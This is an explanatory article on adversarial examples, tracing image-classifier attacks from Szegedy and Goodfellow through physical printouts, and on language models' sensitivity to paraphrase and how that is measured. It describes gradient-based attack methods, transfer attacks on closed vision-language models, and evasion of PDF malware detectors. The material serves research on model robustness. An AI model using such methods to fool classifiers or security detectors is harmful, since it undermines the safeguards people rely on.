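# Adversarial Examples in Neural Networks and the Sensitivity of Language Models to Paraphrase

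## Classifiers, small changes to inputs, and measures of failure

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong even though the correct answer is the same as before. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that changes people could hardly notice made image-recognition networks mislabel photographs. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, have a weakness that looks similar. They sometimes answer a question correctly but get it wrong when it is reworded without changing its meaning. How similar the two failures are depends a good deal on definitions, because researchers change images and texts in different ways and often count the failures differently.

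### How a classifier learns

A classifier is a program that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog". For a photograph, the input is a long row of numbers. The *Introduction* to the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a 200-by-200-pixel colour picture, which takes 120,000 numbers because each pixel has a brightness value for red, green and blue. Classifiers usually give every label a probability, such as 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog, and the label with the highest probability is the answer.

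Nobody knows how to write down a rule that leads from 120,000 brightness values to the word "cat". Programmers instead write a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training sets their values. In a neural network, the parameters control a long chain of calculations, each using the results of the one before. Training requires examples with known labels and a loss, which is a score for how badly the model does on an example. A common loss for classifiers is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. For a picture of a cat, the loss is about 0.1 if the model assigns "cat" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if that probability is only 0.1.

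The gradient is a list of how fast the loss would change if each parameter alone were changed slightly. Gradient descent, the usual training method, uses the gradient to move all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then recalculates the gradient and repeats.

Developers use one part of their labelled data, the training set, to adjust the model's parameters, and hold back another part, the test set, to measure accuracy afterwards. The textbook compares the two to practice exams and a final exam, because a student who memorises the practice questions can do well on them and still fail the final. Test examples normally come from the same source as the training examples, so a high test score only means that the model does well on typical inputs of that kind. It does not guarantee that the model will correctly handle an input that someone built to make it fail.

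Building such an input is a lot like training, as Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, explain in a set of lecture notes. Training holds the examples fixed and changes the parameters, θ, to make the loss small. An attack holds the parameters fixed and changes the input to make the loss large:

- training: choose θ to minimise loss(θ, x, y)
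- attack: choose a small δ to maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y)

Here x is the input, y is its correct label and δ is the perturbation, or change made to the input. The gradient can guide changes to the input as well as to the parameters, because a computer can calculate how the loss changes with each brightness value in much the same way as it does for each parameter.

### Language models as classifiers

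A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and returns a probability for every token that might come next. A multiple-choice question turns this prediction into a classification task, like sorting pictures into cats and dogs.

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, set out the usual procedure. The evaluator takes the question x and one answer option, and reads off the probability that the model gives to the option's first token after the question, then to its second token after the question and the first token, and so on. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to the option's score:

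log P(option | x) = log p(token 1 | x) + log p(token 2 | x, token 1) + …

The option with the highest score is the model's answer.

The scoring method can change which option counts as the model's answer. Suppose option A is a single token with probability 0.2, and option B is two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3. Summing the natural logarithms of these probabilities gives A −1.61 and B −1.90, so A wins. This sum penalizes long options because each extra token lowers the score, so some evaluators divide it by the number of tokens. B then scores −0.95 and wins. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of three-option questions in higher mathematics, uses per-token scores for models whose internals are open. Closed commercial models often do not reveal their token probabilities, so evaluators have to let the model write an answer and then mark the text. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and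 colleagues, 2025) argues that rigid scoring methods cause much of the reported sensitivity to wording.

### The formal definition, and two distances

Write f(x) for the label that a classifier gives to an input x. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, add a "labeling oracle", O, an idealised judge that returns the true label of any input. In their experiments a group of people stands in for it. Start with an input that the classifier gets right, so that f(x) = O(x). A changed input x′ is then an adversarial example, in the sense common in image research, if three things hold:

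- O(x′) = O(x), so the correct label is still the same
- ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, so the distance between the two inputs is within some budget ε
- f(x′) ≠ O(x′), so the classifier is wrong

Researchers commonly measure the distance in one of two ways. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single number.

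Suppose a grey image has four pixels with brightness values of 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1. Raising every pixel by 0.1 gives an L2 distance of √(4 × 0.01) = 0.2 and an L-infinity distance of 0.1. Raising only the first pixel, by 0.2, gives a distance of 0.2 on both measures. An L-infinity limit of 0.1 would therefore allow the first change but not the second, while an L2 limit would treat them the same. In a large picture the two measures can differ much more. If all 120,000 values of the textbook's photograph shift by 0.01, the L-infinity distance is 0.01 and the L2 distance is about 3.5, whereas changing a single value from black to full brightness gives an L2 distance of 1.

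Researchers using this definition usually check the distance and the classifier's mistake, but assume that the correct label hasn't changed. Tramèr and colleagues show that this assumption can be wrong. They changed only 20 pixels of a handwritten 3, and people read the result as a 5. When they altered digit images by hand within an L-infinity limit of 0.4, people changed their label for 88% of the images, compared with 26% at a limit of 0.3. A classifier that keeps its original label for such an image is also making a mistake, because it isn't sensitive enough to the change.

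A better distance would always put inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the original classification task, because anyone who had it could label a new input perfectly by copying the label of the nearest labelled example. A small distance is therefore only a proxy for having the same correct label, though it is a fairly good one for very small changes to photographs.

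### Text has no small steps

The stand-in works much less well for language. A brightness value can rise by 0.01, but tokens are separate items in a vocabulary, and no token lies a hundredth of the way from "film" to "movie". Models convert each token into a list of numbers internally, and an attacker with access could change those numbers slightly, but the result would usually not correspond to any word that anyone could type.

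Two different texts can also always be told apart, whereas two different images can look identical, as Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its effect on meaning. In one of their examples, changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" changed a review classifier's label, though any reader would still take the review as negative. Changing Shakespeare's "summer's day" to "winter's day" is also a one-word edit, but it alters what the line says. Morris and colleagues therefore replace the single distance limit with four kinds of constraint, which an attacker may need in different combinations: the edit must preserve the meaning, keep the text grammatical, stay within a limit on changed characters, and not make the text look tampered with.

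Of these, meaning matters most for a paraphrase, and a person or an automated measure has to judge whether it is preserved. Morris and colleagues propose that people rate from 1 to 5 whether a change preserved the meaning, and that only an average of at least 4 should count. They advise against asking how "similar" two texts are, since people may call two sentences similar when they share nearly all their words but mean different things. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) instead has people label both altered and unaltered texts, so that ordinary human error is not mistaken for an effect of the attack. For film reviews this is a looser test than preserved meaning, since "good" can become "superb" and the review is still positive. The test is stricter for factual questions, where changing one date may change the correct answer.

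Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers often use language models to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. This is circular, because the best automatic tools for the task are the models being tested. Biderman and colleagues call this the "Key Problem" of evaluation. Requiring several judges to agree is a partial remedy. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of decision-making in language models, one model reworded 285 prompts and two others judged the results separately. Removing every rejected item left 262. The researchers then read 50 paraphrases and found no change of meaning. That is reassuring, though finding no changes in a random sample of 50 is still compatible with a true rate of altered meaning of up to about 6%.

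Once the judges have accepted a paraphrase, the test is easy to state. If T is a rewording that preserves meaning, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, expect a reliable system to satisfy

f(x) = f(T(x))

A model is invariant to paraphrase if it gives the same answer to a reworded question as to the original. Answers are the same if their content matches, so "0.25" and "1/4" count as equal. Invariance is a weaker requirement than correctness, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time satisfies it. It also assumes that wording does not affect the correct answer. Morris and colleagues mention an exception, the task of classifying passages as modern or early modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but may change the correct label.

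### Searching for a failure, or sampling at random

A researcher can look for failures by searching for an input that defeats the model, or can change inputs without looking at the model and see how often it fails. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, separate worst-case performance, which the search measures, from average-case performance under common disturbances such as fog, blur and noise. For rewordings, the same distinction gives two quantities:

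- average-case accuracy: the average, over rewordings T, of the probability that f(T(x)) = y
- worst-case accuracy: the probability that f(T(x)) = y for every allowed T

Average-case and worst-case robustness can differ greatly. If one acceptable rewording in a thousand makes a model fail on a question, five random rewordings would reveal the failure about 0.5% of the time, while a thorough search would find it every time. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) describes the same gap geometrically for images. The inputs that a classifier gets wrong form its "error set". Average-case robustness is the chance that a randomly corrupted image falls outside this set, and worst-case robustness is the chance that an ordinary image lies more than ε away from every point in it. An error set can have a very small volume and still lie close to nearly every image.

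Most studies of paraphrase sample rewordings rather than search for ones that cause errors. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), for example, a language model was instructed to reword each test question five ways while preserving its meaning. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) criticises this approach for leaving open how to generate valid paraphrases that expose factual errors. The criticism is fair if the aim is to find weaknesses, but sampling is better for estimating how often ordinary users will encounter failures, provided the sampled wordings resemble what users write. An attack's success rate and the failure rate on random paraphrases measure different things, so comparing them directly makes little sense.

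### Counting answers across several wordings

With several wordings per question, there is more than one way to report a score. Imagine four questions, each in its original wording and three paraphrases:

| Question | Original | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | right |
| B | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| C | wrong | right | right | right |
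| D | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Original accuracy, the usual test result, is 50% because the model gets A and B right. Average accuracy, the share of correct answers over all wordings of all questions, is also 50% because eight of the sixteen answers are right. Anyone who compared only these two numbers would conclude that rewording had no effect.

Strict accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly in every wording tested. It is 25% here, because only A is always answered correctly. Any-wording accuracy is the share answered correctly in at least one wording. It is 75%, because only D is always answered incorrectly. Faghih and colleagues use all of these measures under slightly different names, and also compare the answer to the original wording with the majority answer across wordings. The two answers differ on B and C, half of the questions. The losses on B and the gains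 on C cancel out in the average.

A flip is a change from a right answer to a wrong one, or the reverse, when only the wording changes. B contains three flips away from the right answer and C contains three towards it. Published flip rates do not all count the same events. Hendrycks and Dietterich's "flip probability" for images includes every change of label, even from one wrong label to another. Faghih and colleagues compare the original answer with the majority, so they count B as a single case. Their rate of correct answers lost would be one in two (B, out of A and B).

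Strict and any-wording accuracy also depend on the number of wordings. Adding a wording can never raise strict accuracy or lower any-wording accuracy. If a model had an independent 90% chance of success on each wording, the same model would have a strict accuracy of about 66% with four wordings and 35% with ten. Bad paraphrases also lower strict accuracy. If one paraphrase in twenty has undergone meaning drift, an unintended change of meaning, and these faults occur independently, about a third of questions with eight paraphrases will have at least one faulty wording. Random variation in a model's answers has a similar effect, which is one reason Faghih and colleagues turned off random sampling when they collected answers.

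Faghih and colleagues interpret any-wording accuracy as a sign of knowledge that the model has but does not reliably retrieve. They argue that a lucky guess is very unlikely when the model has to write out the answer itself. That is reasonable for open questions about facts or mathematics, but it would not apply to multiple choice. Someone guessing blindly and independently among four options, over four wordings, would choose the right one at least once about 68% of the time.

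## The first experiments, on image classifiers

In their 2013 experiments, Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change to each photograph that would make a network give a particular wrong label. They had expected a network that does well on test photographs to do well on near copies too, since a tiny change to a photograph doesn't change what it shows.

### Searching for the smallest change

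Write r for the change to the image and l for the wrong label that the attacker wants. The problem is then to

- minimise ‖r‖₂, the L2 size of the change
- subject to f(x + r) = l
- with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

Keeping every pixel value between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness) ensures that the result is a valid image.

This problem is hard to solve exactly. A label jumps from "dog" to "ostrich" without warning, so it gives a search no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition on the label with the loss for label l, which changes smoothly, and minimised

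c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

with the same limits on the pixels. The number c is the price of changing the image. If c is very high, the cheapest option is to leave the image alone and the label stays right. If c is very low, the search can make large changes until the network is confident in l. Szegedy and colleagues searched over c for the point where the change just sufficed. (They write that they looked for the minimum c, but since c multiplies the size of the change, the smallest change comes from the largest c that still produces l.)

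For each c they ran box-constrained L-BFGS, where the "box" keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. L-BFGS is a standard optimisation method that compares successive gradients to estimate how the slope is changing, which allows better steps than plain gradient descent. On a neural network it can settle on a change to the image that isn't the smallest possible, so the published sizes are upper bounds on the smallest change.

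The networks included AlexNet, a leading classifier for ImageNet photographs; a network with about a billion parameters trained on images from YouTube; and several small models for MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits. The search succeeded on every image the researchers tried. They measured distortion as the square root of the average squared change per pixel value. For AlexNet, it averaged 0.0065 over 64 images, or about 1.7 steps on the 0-to-255 scale that image files normally use. The researchers picked their published examples at random, and all of them were classified as "ostrich".

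The digits needed larger changes. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units each had a test error of only 1.64%, but an average distortion of 0.058 reduced its accuracy to 0%. A linear classifier, which has no hidden layers, reached 0% at 0.062. Szegedy and colleagues also trained a linear classifier with a very heavy penalty on large parameters, known as weight decay. Its accuracy reached 0% only at 0.14, but it misclassified 20% of the unaltered test digits.

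Random noise did less damage than the adversarial changes, even when it was far larger. With Gaussian noise whose standard deviation was 1, the full range from black to white, people could hardly read the digits, yet accuracy was still 51%. The adversarial changes were about a sixteenth of that size and reduced accuracy to zero. The direction of a change evidently matters much more than its size.

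Szegedy and colleagues also calculated an upper bound on how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change in its input. The bounds for the eight layers range from 2.75 to 11, and multiplying them gives a bound of about 790,000 for the whole network. The real magnification may be far lower. A small bound would have been more informative, because it would have proved that no adversarial example exists within a certain distance of a given image.

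### The same examples on other networks

To test whether each network has its own accidental weak spots, Szegedy and colleagues took the examples they had made for one MNIST model and gave them to the others. The table shows the results for five of their six models. Each figure is the percentage of altered digits that the model at the top of the column got wrong, and the last row gives that model's ordinary error on the same digits, unaltered.

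| Examples made for | Distortion | Linear, light decay | Linear, medium decay | Two layers of 100 | Two layers of 200 | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, light decay | 0.062 | 100 | 11.7 | 2 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Linear, medium decay | 0.1 | 87.1 | 100 | 35.9 | 27.3 | 9.8 |
| Two layers of 100 | 0.058 | 28.9 | 13.7 | 100 | 6.6 | 2 |
| Two layers of 200 | 0.065 | 38.2 | 14 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 |
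| Autoencoder | 0.086 | 23.4 | 16 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 100 |
| No change | 0 | 6.7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

The autoencoder is a classifier built on a network that first learned to reproduce its input. Between different models the error ranges from 2% to 87.1%. The highest figure comes from two linear classifiers that differ only in their weight decay. In the opposite direction the same pair gives 11.7%, barely above the 10% that the model gets wrong anyway. The range is partly explained by how much the images were distorted, since the examples that transferred best were also the most distorted. Still, the two deeper networks made no errors on the unaltered digits or under random noise of 0.1, so their error rates of 6.6% and 20.3% on each other's examples show a real but modest effect.

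All of these models had learned from the same digits, which might have given them the same weaknesses. Szegedy and colleagues therefore split the 60,000 training images into two halves and trained networks on each. Examples made for a network trained on one half raised the error of a network trained on the other to between 5.1% and 8.2%, compared with 2.2% to 2.6% for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the changes to a distortion of 0.1, the error rose to between 22% and 50%, while noise of that size still gave less than 3%. Two networks trained on the same half got at least 96% of each other's enlarged examples wrong. Shared training data therefore accounts for much of the transfer, but not all.

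The paper also describes an early attempt to train on adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues kept a pool of them, constantly replaced some with new ones, and mixed them into the training data of a network with two layers of 100 units. Its test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weight decay alone and about 1.3% for dropout, a method that switches off random units during training. They saw a gain only when they altered the outputs of the network's internal layers as well as its input images. These error rates are for ordinary digits and don't measure whether the retrained network would have resisted a new attack.

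### Malware and models that the attacker cannot inspect

Attacks on classifiers are older than this work. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, traces them back to spam filters, where the first systematic studies dealt with linear classifiers. Researchers then hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be safer. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) tested this hope with a gradient-based attack.

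Szegedy and colleagues chose a wrong label and looked for the smallest change that would produce it. Biggio and colleagues instead limited the size of the change and, within that limit, lowered the classifier's score for "malicious" as far as possible, because a slight adjustment to the detector would be enough to catch a file that only just passed as harmless.

Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on detectors for malicious PDF files, which counted about 100 different keywords in each file's internal structure. An attacker can easily add keywords to a PDF but can't easily remove them without breaking the file, so the attack was only allowed to add them. With the detectors set to raise a false alarm on 0.5% of harmless files, 5 to 10 additions were nearly always enough to get past a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. Neural networks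 at first seemed much harder to evade because their score was almost flat around many malicious files, so the gradient gave the search little direction. The networks became much easier to evade when the researchers added a term that drew the search towards files resembling known harmless ones, which showed that the early resistance had come from a weakness of the attack.

The changes to a PDF don't have to be invisible to a person. The file only has to remain malicious, and it does because the changes remove nothing. In this respect the experiment is closer to rewording a question than the work on photographs is, since the changes are whole items and the correct label stays the same for some reason other than a small distance between the original and the altered input.

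The attack also worked without access to the detector's parameters. Biggio and colleagues considered an attacker who collects 100 files, gets the detector's classification of each, and trains a substitute detector on those classifications. Attacks built using the substitute were only slightly less effective than attacks built using the real detector.

Later researchers combined this idea with transfer between image networks. An attacker can target several known networks at once, on the theory that a change that fools them all will probably fool another. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, did this with ten ImageNet networks and tested the images on two others. The attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, depending on the kind of image. When the researchers flipped each change upside down before adding it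 to the picture, the two networks changed their answers on fewer than 1.5% of images. The changes were large enough to see, up to 32 or 40 brightness levels out of 255, but the flipped versions had the same size and texture, so neither size nor texture can explain the attacks' success.

### Printed images in front of a camera

All of this happened inside a computer, where an attacker controls every pixel. A camera adds blur, noise and shifts in colour. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed altered ImageNet photographs on an office printer, took pictures of the pages with a phone, and gave the cropped pictures to the network that they had attacked, Inception v3. They used 102 randomly chosen images for each setting. The results below are for changes of at most 16 brightness levels:

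| Method | Unaltered, digital | Altered, digital | Unaltered, photographed | Altered, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 85.3% | 36.3% | 79.8% | 36.4% |
| Many small steps | 81.4% | 28.4% | 72.9% | 49.0% |
| Many small steps towards the least likely label | 79.4% | 1.0% | 71.1% | 60.0% |

The one-step method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, moves every pixel value by the full amount in whichever direction raises the loss. It was the weakest attack on the digital files, and the camera hardly affected it. The attack towards the least likely label left only 1% of the digital images correctly classified, but accuracy rose to 60% after the images were printed and photographed. This attack makes precise changes that depend on exact pixel values, which the camera disturbs. With 102 images per setting, each percentage could be off by up to ten points, but the gap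 between the two methods on the digital files is far larger.

Because an attacker could choose which pictures to print, Kurakin and colleagues repeated the test with images on which the digital attack had succeeded with at least 80% confidence. With the one-step method, accuracy on the photographs fell to 5.1%. But with the many-step methods, photographing the prints undid the attack more often than it had for random images, apparently because high confidence in the wrong label was a sign of a fragile change.

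They also showed several of the prints to an image-recognition app on a phone, whose network they had not used to make them. The app mislabelled these prints too, but they gave no success rate. In all of these tests the camera pointed roughly straight at the page, a limit that *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) also stresses. Other groups went further, testing 3D-printed objects and altered road signs filmed from a moving car. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes both.

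The fragile changes can survive printing if the attacker accounts for it when making them. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), ordinary digital attacks again failed after printing. The researchers then calculated the loss from the network's outputs on photographed printouts instead of the digital files. With this method, changes of 2 to 16 brightness levels reduced accuracy to zero in many cases. The same images, made to work after being printed and photographed, did poorly as attacks when fed in digitally.

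### The same images shown to people

Elsayed and colleagues tested the usual assumption that adversarial examples don't fool people. Their experiment involved 38 people, who saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and then chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog". People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on unaltered ones or on pictures with the change turned upside down, though the second difference was borderline for spiders and snakes. In another condition both labels were wrong, for instance when an aeroplane altered towards "dog" appeared in a session about cats and dogs. People then picked the attack's target label more often than chance.

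To people with unlimited time, the altered pictures generally still looked like what they were. But the changes were big, and big changes can cover up useful details. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found some sign of this in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. With no time limit, people mislabelled 13.5% of such cat and dog pictures, compared with 8.9% of the upside-down controls.

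Veerabadran and colleagues therefore tested much smaller changes. They showed people two altered copies of one photograph, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like a target, such as a cat, even if the photograph was of an omelette. When the changes were only 2 brightness levels, people chose the copy that the attack had pushed towards the target 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A network that had not been used to make the images chose that copy 85.3% of the time. With 389 participants, the two-point difference is statistically reliable but tiny, and people rarely mislabelled an altered picture shown on its own, even at 16 levels.

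Researchers also disagree about whether people can predict a network's mistakes. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone found that people often could, for a wide range of images including patterns like television static. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović and colleagues found that agreement between people and networks depended on which images and answer options the researchers had picked, and fell to near chance once they controlled for these. Even if Zhou and Firestone are right, people can guess what a network would call an image without being fooled by it themselves. The evidence that adversarial changes mislead people in ordinary viewing is weak, unlike the evidence that they mislead networks.

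### Image models in 2025 and 2026

More than a decade later, the problem remains unsolved. RobustBench is a public ranking of image classifiers that have been hardened against attack, mostly by training on adversarial examples. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the ranking's best ImageNet model classifies 78.80% of unaltered images correctly, and 62.12% when an attack may change each pixel value by up to 4 levels out of 255. The best ordinary classifier reaches 91% on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, a set of very small images in ten categories, the leading hardened model scores 93.6% without an attack and 75.28% with changes of up to 8 levels. The newest entry in the ranking dates from 2024, so these figures may understate what is possible now.

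Hardened models also don't classify images the way people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 pictures on which two such models disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four models used to make the pictures matched an individual person's choice about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority view of the other participants matched it at least 85% of the time. The models' average had to be near 50%, because each choice matched exactly one of the two models that disagreed. A fairer comparison uses 17 other hardened models that had no role in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, whereas people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

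Vision-language models, which take pictures and text and reply in text, have the same weakness. They use a vision encoder, a network that turns a picture into numbers the language model can use. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports that attacking the encoder alone was enough to cause failures in several models and took much less computation than attacking the whole system. *XSPA* (2026) describes large vision-language models as still vulnerable both when they choose labels and when they answer freely, and notes that one altered picture can cause errors in several tasks that rely on the same encoder.

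An attacker has to rely on transfer to attack closed commercial models. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) cites a March 2025 paper whose title reports a success rate of over 90% against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. OpenAI has since replaced all three with stronger models, so that rate can't be assumed to hold for the current ones. Success is also harder to define for free-form answers than for labels. *XSPA* used GPT-4 to judge whether an answer's meaning had changed, because counting shared words misses many real changes. Tests with paraphrases have the same difficulty, since one language model has to grade another.

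### How often the failures occur unprovoked

Szegedy and colleagues suggested an explanation for how networks can do well on test sets when adversarial examples lie so close to ordinary pictures. They proposed that the examples sit in "low-probability" pockets, which random sampling would hardly ever hit even though they exist near virtually every test image. They compared them to the rational numbers, the fractions, which lie arbitrarily close to every point on the number line although a number drawn at random is practically never one. The comparison can't be exact, because a network's scores change continuously, so a clearly misclassified image is surrounded by a small region of misclassified images that has some volume.

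Their noise tests fit the idea that this volume is small. In the experiment with the split training data, the networks misclassified 2% to 2.1% of unaltered test digits, and 2.6% to 2.8% after random noise of 0.1 was added. Adversarial changes of the same size made each network misclassify every digit.

The smallest change that makes a network fail varies from picture to picture. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017) measured how much accuracy a network loses as the permitted change grows. For small changes made by the common attacks, the drop in accuracy was roughly proportional to the size of the change in every network and dataset they tried. Changes of at most 0.2 brightness levels reduced the accuracy of ImageNet models by 10% to 25%. An ordinary image file can't store a change that small, because it records only whole levels.

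The searches therefore show that almost every image tested has a misclassified image close to it, but not how often a camera would produce such an image by accident, which Szegedy and colleagues admitted they didn't know.

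## Theories of why small changes flip a classifier

Szegedy and colleagues pictured adversarial examples as rare pockets scattered among ordinary images, but did not explain why training would produce them. Later researchers have looked for a cause in how networks add up their inputs, the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, patterns in the training data that people can't see, and how networks store what they have learned. More than one of these explanations may be right.

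### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A positive score means one label and a negative score means the other. A change η to the input moves the score by w·η. Suppose that no single value may change by more than ε. An attacker who wants to raise the score should then raise every input that has a positive weight by ε, and lower every input that has a negative weight by ε. Each input contributes ε times the absolute size of its weight, so the total is

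w·η = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

If each of n pixels can change by at most ε and the average size of a weight is m, the score can move by up to εmn. This shift grows with n, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same.

With 1,000 inputs, weights of 0.1 or −0.1, and ε = 0.01, each input can move the score by only 0.001, but if they all move it in the same direction, it changes by 1. If the direction of each change is random, most of the changes cancel out, and the total is typically about 0.001 × √1,000, or 0.03. The aligned change has about 32 times the effect of a random one of the same size, which would explain why random noise did so little damage in the early experiments.

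A neural network isn't linear as a whole, but developers build it largely from linear pieces because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that over a short distance the loss should therefore change almost linearly, with its gradient playing the part of the weights. That gives the fast gradient sign method, the one-step attack that Kurakin and colleagues later tried on printed photographs:

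η = ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

The sign is +1 or −1 for each pixel. The attack needs only one gradient calculation, whereas the search that Szegedy and colleagues used needed many. If the loss curved sharply, a single step in a straight line would often miss. It seldom did:

| Classifier | Images | ε | Error on altered images | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (softmax) | MNIST digits | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
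| Maxout network | MNIST digits | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several linear functions. A change of 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white, is easy to see, but people can still read the digits.

Goodfellow and colleagues also moved one digit image progressively further along the attack direction. The scores for the ten labels changed in nearly straight segments, and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. The mistakes also don't seem to be quirks of individual networks that averaging would remove, since an ensemble of twelve networks still misclassified 91.1% of the digits when the attack targeted the whole ensemble.

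They then retrained a maxout network, giving equal weight to the loss on ordinary digits and the loss on digits altered by the fast gradient sign method, and regenerated the altered digits as the network changed. Its error on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though its average confidence when it made a mistake was still 81.4%. They tested the network with the same one-step attack they had used in training, so a longer search might well have found more failures. Training with random changes of the same maximum size hardly helped (the error was 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise), as the arithmetic above suggests. Adversarial training also made a larger version of the network slightly better on ordinary digits, with an average error of 0.782% over five runs, against 1.14% without it.

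Linearity might also explain transfer. If different networks learn roughly the same weights from the same task, a change that fools one should fool the others. On altered digits that both the maxout network and a linear classifier got wrong, the two chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, which is confident only near points it has stored, agreed with the maxout network 54.3% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that linear behaviour is a major cause of transfer, though not the only one. Some of the agreement could come from digits that look alike, such as 4 and 9.

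### The tilted boundary

Shifting the score by 1 flips the label only if the original score was smaller than 1. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) pointed out that the score also grows with the number of inputs if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution. The shift then stays the same size relative to the score, so extra dimensions don't help the attacker.

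They tested this by enlarging handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which gave about 51 times as many inputs. A linear support vector machine had an error of 2.7% at both sizes. Making it misclassify 99% of the digits took a change with an L2 size of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread evenly, both come to about 0.16 per pixel, so the larger images were no easier to attack. However, enlarging a picture mostly adds pixels that resemble their neighbours, so the test doesn't show what happens when the added inputs carry new information.

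Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Every image has 10,000 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the noise and separated the classes perfectly. To fool it, an attacker has to turn the black half grey and then towards white, at which point a person would change the label too. A linear classifier with many inputs therefore doesn't always have adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues had written that a linear model "can" have them, which is still true, but their argument doesn't explain how to tell which problems will.

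Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the fact that real images occupy only a thin slice of all possible combinations of pixel values. A boundary can separate the classes well inside that slice but tilt so that it passes very close to the data just outside the slice. For example, suppose a classifier takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and the data has one class at (1, 0) and the other at (−1, 0), so x₂ is always zero. A classifier with the score x₁ + kx₂ gets every example right whatever the value of k, so accuracy on ordinary data gives no reason to prefer one value over another. If k is 0, the boundary is at a distance of 1 from each class. If k is 10, it is only about 0.1 away, and lowering x₂ by slightly more than 0.1 flips the label of the point at (1, 0).

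If tilting is the cause, regularisation that penalises large weights should help. Tanay and Griffin found that strong regularisation made linear classifiers less vulnerable, while weak regularisation led to strong adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues also found that their linear classifier with very heavy weight decay took the largest changes to fool, but it made many more ordinary errors. Tanay and Griffin worked out their mathematics only for linear classifiers, and a deep network's boundary can bend in ways that a single angle doesn't describe.

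### Errors close to every point on a sphere

Both explanations treat the vulnerability as a flaw in what the classifier has learned. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) considers whether it could instead result from the shape of the data and a very small number of ordinary errors.

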